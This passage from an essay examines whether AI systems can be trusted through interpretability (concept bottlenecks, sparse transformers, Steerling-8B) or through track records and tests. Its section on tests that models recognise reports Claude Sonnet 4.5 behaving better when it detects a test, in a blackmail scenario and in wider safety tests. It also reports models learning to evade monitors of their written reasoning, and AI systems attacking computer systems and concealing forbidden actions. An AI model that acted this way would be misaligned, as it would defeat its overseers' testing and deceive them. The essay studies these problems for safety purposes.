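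### Would a large symbolic model be readable?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth turned this into a general objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), using a well-known causal diagram. In the diagram, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on the labels that make the diagram look so easy to interpret. The same structure could describe how the season affects someone's sleep through room temperature and exercise.

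If we replace the labels with random strings, we have to find out what each node corresponds to in the world, which is the same problem researchers face with a neuron. Wentworth even thinks we may be lucky that neural networks are becoming the dominant approach, because an unlabelled node at least doesn't give people a false sense that they understand it.

The argument is most convincing for models that a machine has learned. A person can name five nodes they drew themselves, but nobody is going to name a billion nodes that an algorithm inferred from data. This is a problem for Ruthenis's plan to compress knowledge of the world into symbols, because the compression wouldn't produce names that people understand.

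Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. Suppose a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs only 5. The program is obviously easier to interpret. If the network needs a quadrillion and the program a trillion, the program still has a thousand times fewer, but nobody can read either. Byrnes expected a model of the whole world to be like the second case, even if it started out as a tidy set of modules. It would have to include things like a great mathematician's hunches, which seem hard to label in English.

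Others in the discussion defended structure more strongly. One pointed out that if researchers discovered that a neural network was running a standard inference method on a huge probabilistic model, they would count this as major progress, even if none of the model's nodes were labelled. Someone who builds the probabilistic model directly starts with that knowledge. The structure also restricts what the system can compute, so an inspector has fewer places to look for something dangerous.

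Another gave examples of large symbolic models that people manage to work with, including the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates how light forms an image. No one understands all of either program, but people wrote them in modules with known purposes, so an engineer can fix a fault in the shadows without understanding the rest.

Labels and modules do reduce the work, at least when the people who write them also decide what the parts do. The examples don't show that an algorithm can produce the same kind of order by itself. Wentworth's opponents mostly had hand-built systems in mind, and judging by XCON, even those stay manageable only if someone keeps the boundaries between modules clear.

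### Concept bottlenecks

People can also choose the labels for a neural network's concepts before training it. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which first predict these chosen concepts and then use only them to give an answer. One of their tests was grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

Suppose that such a model uses two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and calculates

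severity = 2 × bone spurs + 1 × narrowed joint

For one X-ray, the model scores bone spurs at 0.1 and narrowing at 0.8, so the severity is 2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.0. A radiologist sees an obvious spur in the picture and changes the first score to 1, which raises the severity to 2.8. She has corrected the mistake without retraining anything, and she knows why the answer changed. But she can't see why the model missed the spur, because the part that turns the picture into concepts is an ordinary neural network.

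This design has a problem called leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The score might be 0.90 for articles about men's sport and 0.92 for articles about women's. A reader would take either score to mean that the article is about sport, but the next stage can learn in training to magnify the small difference and use it.

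Leakage also affects corrections. An editor who changes the score to 1.0 means only that the article is definitely about sport, but the next stage may treat any score above 0.91 as a sign that it's about women. An inspector can see the whole calculation and predict exactly how a change to the score will affect the answer, yet the score's label is incomplete, as McDermott warned. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but it would also discard legitimate uncertainty, and a model with many concepts could still leak information through the combination of concepts it switches on.

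### Cutting most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a model's connections readable instead of relying on labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

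They wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining part, called the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has two steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
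2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

The researchers' complete diagram of this circuit has only nine connections. The models could still do their tasks when the researchers switched off everything except the circuits for those tasks, but performance collapsed when they switched off only those circuits.

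A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Over 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a simple list, which has one opening bracket, and 0.2 for a list inside another list, which has two. But in a nested list of 100 tokens the average falls to 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a simple list. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model did use too few closing brackets on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

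This is the best support in the record for the argument that reading a system can reveal failures before they happen. A description of the mechanism led to a new prediction that proved correct, whereas reading Dennett's chess program wouldn't have revealed its habit of bringing the queen out early. However, the researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

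In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how much of such a model people could read without first choosing a task. They switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, such as before a certain group of numbers. They counted a rule only if it still worked on ten new samples of text.

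| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparsity made a large difference, since the two story models have the same architecture. But even in the best case, 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule for when they matter. Such a rule also doesn't explain what a weight contributes.

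Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. They could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. For a given number of weights, making a model sparser made it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Rudin's view that readable models needn't perform worse doesn't seem to hold for this kind of readability in language models.

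The researchers hope to use sparse models as a guide to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and trained translators to convert between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

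### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs says that models can have readable structure without large sacrifices. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter language model as the first that can trace every token it produces to the input, to concepts that people understand, and to training data.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes Steerling's main addition, a concept bottleneck between the last layer and the output. Before predicting a word, Steerling turns its final vector into scores for about 33,000 known concepts, which have labels, and about 100,000 unknown ones, which the model develops in training. An automated system drew the known concepts from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

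The score for each possible next word is a sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

For the word "goal", a football concept might add 2.1 to the score, a legal concept might subtract 0.3, an unknown concept might add 0.9, and the remainder might add 0.4. The score is then 3.1. Because the score is a sum, removing football lowers it by exactly 2.1, so this breakdown explains the last step better than a separate model that only imitates the network. But it doesn't explain why the earlier layers, which contain most of the model, made football active. And if the remainder made up most of the score, the named concepts would explain very little.

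Several important claims about Steerling come only from its maker:

- Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, report that its average score on standard tests is within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.
- In their experiments, the bottleneck's effect on performance stayed small and roughly constant as models grew, while their measures of interpretability improved. The experiments covered a thousandfold range of computing power, but their largest model is still far smaller than the leading ones.
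- Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay that the company's chief executive revised in March 2026, reports that suppressing certain concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than further training on 10,000 labelled examples did.

The company's descriptions of the model don't entirely agree. Adebayo calls it "fully transparent by design" and writes that users can trace which training documents drove an output. Madsen and colleagues, including Adebayo, are more careful. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the documents it retrieves are only those it represents similarly to its output, so they may not have influenced that output.

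### An outside test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing Steerling's concepts could correct dangerous mistakes. They gave it descriptions of patients and checked whether its replies identified those who needed urgent attention. Steerling caught 47 of the 132 dangerous cases that a physician had written for the study and missed the other 85. The researchers then changed the scores of 20 concepts associated with each type of danger.

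| Change to the concepts | Missed dangers it corrected, out of 85 | Correct detections it spoiled, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the 20 related concepts | 17 | 25 |
| Set them to high levels seen in correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Switch off random concepts | 26 | 29 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, and every change in the table spoiled a larger share of correct answers than it fixed of wrong ones. An ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was easier to correct. When the researchers pushed its activations strongly along a direction that separated its correct detections from its misses, they fixed 19 of 79 misses and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct answers. Most of the misses remained, and the researchers had no random comparison at the same strength.

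Basu and colleagues report that 99.92% of the scores for Steerling's concepts were below 0.01. With 33,732 concepts, that still leaves about 27 active at a time, which may well be enough to describe a sentence, so the figure alone doesn't support their view that the concepts have little effect on the output. Their experiments are better evidence, but they cover one medical task, and the researchers judged the replies by searching for keywords, which missed some correct advice. They also describe the concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs describes a general library drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, which may have no good concept for a patient who needs urgent care.

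The study doesn't disprove the company's result on harmful outputs, since suppressing a topic may be much easier than improving a medical judgement. But a labelled control doesn't necessarily do what a user needs, and in this case the only way to find out was to try it.

### What stayed readable as systems grew

Individual parts stayed readable in systems of almost any size. An engineer could read one of XCON's 6,200 rules as easily as one of MYCIN's 500, and a user can read the label on any of Steerling's 33,000 known concepts. But as systems grew, it became harder to work out what the parts would do together and whether their names described them correctly. In Lipton's terms, these systems can remain decomposable long after they stop being simulatable.

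Growth caused the least trouble where people had divided the work into modules and kept the divisions explicit, as in RenderMan and the reorganised XCON. This took a great deal of skilled labour, and Cyc shows how much it takes when the subject is all of common sense. Sparse transformers replace the labour with computing power, but they need so much that building capable models this way has so far been impractical. If Guide Labs' figures are right, Steerling avoids most of the labour and extra computing by making only the last step readable.

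Readable parts have helped people most with specific jobs, such as finding the source of a wrong conclusion in MYCIN or predicting that a system would fail on long lists. None of these systems earned trust just by being readable. MYCIN's advice had to pass a blind test, and Digital relied on XCON because its configurations usually worked.

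## Can a system be trusted without reading its insides?

The judges who rated MYCIN's prescriptions never saw its rules. Doctors also accept many treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies people's moods. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used these drugs to argue that hospitals should care more about whether an AI system works than about whether anyone can explain it.

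### Drugs, trials and reliable processes

London also warned that a good explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they knew were a sign of danger. The drugs did suppress them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The doctors had correctly understood how the drugs affected the heartbeat, but it took a trial to show that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

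London proposes allowing an AI system only for the specific tasks on which people have tested it. Such testing wouldn't satisfy a defendant who has a right to the reasons for a decision, but a patient may reasonably care more about getting better than about knowing the reasons for a treatment.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a similar view in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence that a simulation is such a process. Engineers can check its code and compare its results with measurements, test whether small changes in the assumptions leave the results largely the same, look at how often similar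 simulations have succeeded or failed, and draw on experts' knowledge of the subject.

A process is reliable only for some range of cases, and somebody has to choose the range. A weather model may predict tomorrow's temperature very well but be useless for next month's. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it matters a great deal for driverless cars.

### 270 million miles

Waymo's cars have one of the best records of any AI system that works in the open world. In "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026), Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi can rely on that figure without knowing anything about the car's internal states.

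The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The answer is about 3/r, where r is the human death rate per mile. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles, so even 270 million miles without a death would fall just short.

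The 82% figure is also weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations. According to the same report, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these failures don't appear in its injury figures. The 82% could be right even if the cars handle closures badly. The company paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, and continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

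Waymo could respond by counting only journeys that resemble the one in question, but it isn't always possible to tell which cases are similar. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling patient. She wants to know how well the model did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the patient's disease, and she is asking the model because she doesn't know what the disease is.

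Records also go out of date. When engineers change the software to deal with closures, many of the 270 million miles become evidence about an earlier version.

### Why people are a poor comparison

People trust doctors and taxi drivers without inspecting their brains. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that this works partly because related abilities mostly come together in people. Someone who can explain how a disease develops can usually recognise it and predict its course, so an examiner who tests one of these abilities learns something about the others. In a language model, different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the diagnosis, and one may be much better than the other.

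*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested models on questions most people find easy. It ranked 19 kinds of question by how well people did and by how well models did. The correlation between the rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean that one was the exact reverse of the other. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. People and models answered partly different questions, and the researchers had chosen questions that made models fail, so only the order of the tasks means much. But the rankings are enough to show that an examiner can't assume a model that passes the part of an exam people find hard would also pass the part they find easy.

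Second opinions from AI models are also less useful. Two doctors trained in different places will often make different mistakes. In one of Kelly's groups of four similar questions, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three competing companies, failed the same question. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions drew only 11 in total. A hospital that replaced its doctors with copies of a single model would have even less variety, and every ward could soon repeat the same mistake.

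People also have a licence to lose, and most of them will be much the same next year. An AI system can change overnight.

### Right once and right every time

A track record takes years to build and covers only what has already happened, so developers also test their models in advance. Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try, but Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often it is right on every try when a task is repeated.

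The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in names, wording or picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The strict score is the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

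If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, so a single slip cuts the question's score to a third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the score for the family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Expected if errors were random |
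|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column shows the score we would expect if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, which is the single-try score raised to the power of 16. The real scores are much higher because each model's errors are concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got most questions right every time and a few wrong every time.

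Consistent answers make a model more predictable, but they also mean that asking again may not reveal a mistake. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on satellite images of changing land, ran each of 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193, wrong every time on 20, and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 13. A user who looked for disagreement between runs would find those 13 but could miss the 20.

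The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had gotten wrong, so the strict scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked the same person four times. Kelly and colleagues had four people try one question from each family, once each, and 90.8% of those answers were right, which is below the single-try score of most of the leading models.

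Test results also depend on the model's settings. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less before answering, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. A company that tests a model at its most thorough setting but then runs it with less reasoning has tested a slightly different system from the one it uses.

### Tests that the model recognises

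Unlike a tablet in a clinical trial, a language model can often tell when it is being tested. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more willing to misbehave when researchers made it harder for the model to detect signs of a test. The same problem affected Anthropic's wider safety tests, where Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour was unexpectedly 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The rate rose to about 8% when Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations.

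Suppose a model would misbehave in 8% of the situations it takes to be real, and testers give it 50 scenarios.

- If it never recognises a test, its chance of getting through all 50 without misbehaving is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. A clean result is then strong evidence that the model is safer than this.
- If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance is 0.992⁵⁰, or about 67%.
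- If it recognises every test, it will certainly pass. A safe model would pass as well, so the result tells the testers nothing.

In the last case, testers need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, not just more scenarios. They can replay real conversations, which measured misbehaviour more accurately in 2026 research listed in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers. The digest also reports that models trained on text describing how tests work went on to score as safer, and that models trained on text about monitors of written reasoning learned to evade those monitors. This makes testing harder, because any published account of a safety test may end up in the training data of the models the test is meant for.

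### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For some tasks, nobody needs to trust the system, because people can check what it produces. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues mention the version that Levent Alpöge published for the proof checker Lean.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. In Lean, a statement of it looks roughly like this: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A proof would follow the statement and might run to many thousands of lines. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a neural network wrote the proof.

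People still have to trust the statement of the theorem and Lean's kernel, which is small and which many experts have examined. Suppose someone defined ζ incorrectly, as a function that is never zero. The Riemann hypothesis would then be trivially true, because it only concerns the function's zeros, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. So a mathematician has to read the definitions and the statement carefully, but can leave checking the proof to Lean.

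### From proofs to guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of assurance from theorems to AI systems that act in the world. The approach needs a mathematical specification of what the system must never do, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

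Take a simplified insulin pump. The specification is that the patient's blood glucose must never fall below 4. The world model is that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. A neural network that nobody can read suggests each dose, and a simple gate reduces it, if necessary, to

(glucose − 4) / 2

If glucose is at 10, the gate allows at most 3 units, which would lower glucose to 4. The pump meets the specification whatever the network outputs.

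Now the patient goes for a run, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so each unit lowers glucose by 3. The gate still allows 3 units. Glucose falls from 10 to 1, which could kill the patient. The proof is valid, but the world model doesn't include exercise.

An engineer could add exercise, illness and alcohol to an insulin pump's world model, and the pump would still be one of the easier cases. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) note in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that even stating formally what safety means can be hard for a complex task. A specification for Waymo's cars would have to define a closed road in a way that covers a row of cones, a handwritten sign and two patrol cars parked across the lanes. The world model would have to predict what the officers do next. For a chatbot that gives marriage advice, nobody knows how to write the specification or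 the world model.

Proving that an AI system's output meets a specification works best in domains that people have already formalized, such as software. Programmers have proved that some important programs do what their specifications require, including the core of the seL4 operating system in 2009. An AI system that writes programs could supply a proof with each one, and its users wouldn't need to know how the system works internally. They would still have to read the specification, so trust would still depend on something explicit and readable, but outside the network.

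### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Even where everything is formal, there is a limit to what a perfectly trustworthy system can do. Panigrahy and Sharan proved that no system can have all three of these properties, as they define them:

- Accurate: it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- Trusted: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- Human-level: whenever a person can solve a problem and prove that the solution is right, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

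In the simplest version of the proof, a system A predicts whether computer programs eventually stop. A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. We write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G then runs forever if A outputs "G stops", and stops immediately if A outputs anything else.

1. If A answered "G stops", G would run forever and A would be wrong. Since A is accurate, it never gives this answer.
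2. Therefore G stops.
3. People who trust A can follow the first two steps, so they can prove that G stops.
4. A can never say so, and is therefore not human-level.

Engineers could train a new system that gets G right, but then someone could write another program that refers to the new system. The paper also proves similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems whose probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth.

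The theorem is correct, but it rules out little of what AI could do. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system might solve a vast number of other problems. A person can face the same limitation. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both yes and no would be wrong, so she has to stay silent to remain accurate, though everyone else in the room can see that the right answer is no.

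The theorem gives no advantage to readable systems either. The proof applies to any program A, including one made entirely of logical sentences, whether people trust A because they have tested it, proved things about it or read every line. The definition of trust is also much stricter than people usually need. People rely on doctors and bridges with good evidence and a little doubt, and the theorem's third step fails if people think only that A is probably accurate.

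### Two laboratories change their plans

Some researchers who used to aim for a full account of what happens inside a network now look for particular facts that would make other evidence more reliable. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method that might work.

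Sonnet 4.5 is their main example. Subtracting one direction from its activations showed that a clean test result was misleading, and this didn't require anything close to a complete understanding of the model. The team drew a similar lesson from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these rebuilt a model's activations, but came to think they had learned little from the scores. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, and it mostly didn't. That result is evidence against the hope that readable parts make a system more reliable.

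One reader of the announcement replied that important discoveries rarely come from this kind of planning, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but points out that Nanda and colleagues don't explain how researchers would notice that a stand-in task had stopped tracking the real problem. For example, a team that measured its success by how rarely a model mentions being tested might only teach the model to stop mentioning it.

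Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later, partly because models now write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey also wants the team to trace the causes of misbehaviour and predict how training will affect a model. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which they can't learn from a track record or a test.

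Trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than readable neurons do, so this kind of inspection doesn't always need readable parts. But classifiers need labelled examples, and Shone and Dunlap point out that neurons can be used without labels or further training. That could be useful against a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has collected examples of yet.

### Sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann think inspecting a model can give people a reason to trust it, as well as reveal its faults. Their doctor needs something that carries over from past cases to the patient in front of her, and for this they propose "sound circuitry". Soundness comes in degrees, but roughly, part of a network is sound for a given task and range of cases if its states correspond to the things that matter for the task, its steps follow the real connections between those things, and it would reliably give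 right answers if it controlled the output.

One of their examples is a diagnosis by Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic's researchers had traced. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. This suggests that the model had not simply learned that these words tend to appear together. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit its second hypothesis, a problem with the bile ducts.

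This supports trusting the model to make that kind of diagnosis in that kind of patient. It doesn't show how the model would diagnose a child with a fever, because the connections are specific to one disease.

A more general mechanism can support more trust. Queloz and Beckmann describe research by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on how Llama 3.1 8B adds. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns the question into 8 + 6, gets 14, and converts this to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. These neurons represent the answer as positions on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with 20 positions tells these apart. This fits fairly well with the earlier finding that language models do arithmetic by rules of thumb, since a rule such as "the answer ends in 4" picks out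 one position on a circle with ten.

Someone who knows about these neurons can better judge which past cases are relevant. If the model also uses them to answer a new question, its record on other sums is good evidence of whether the answer is right, even if the question is about months and the record is about money.

But a sound mechanism helps only when the model uses it, and models often have several ways to do the same thing. Chen and colleagues (2026), whom Queloz and Beckmann cite, searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own. They then repeated the search, discouraging the use of connections they had already found. After twenty searches they had several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was essential. A model might therefore use its sound mechanism in every case researchers examined and a cruder one for the next patient.

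To rule that out, the doctor would need evidence about this particular case. She could ask an engineer to trace how the model reached its answer, but the trace is only an approximation, and interpretability methods sometimes find structure in networks that have none. She can also order the test the model suggests and check the result.
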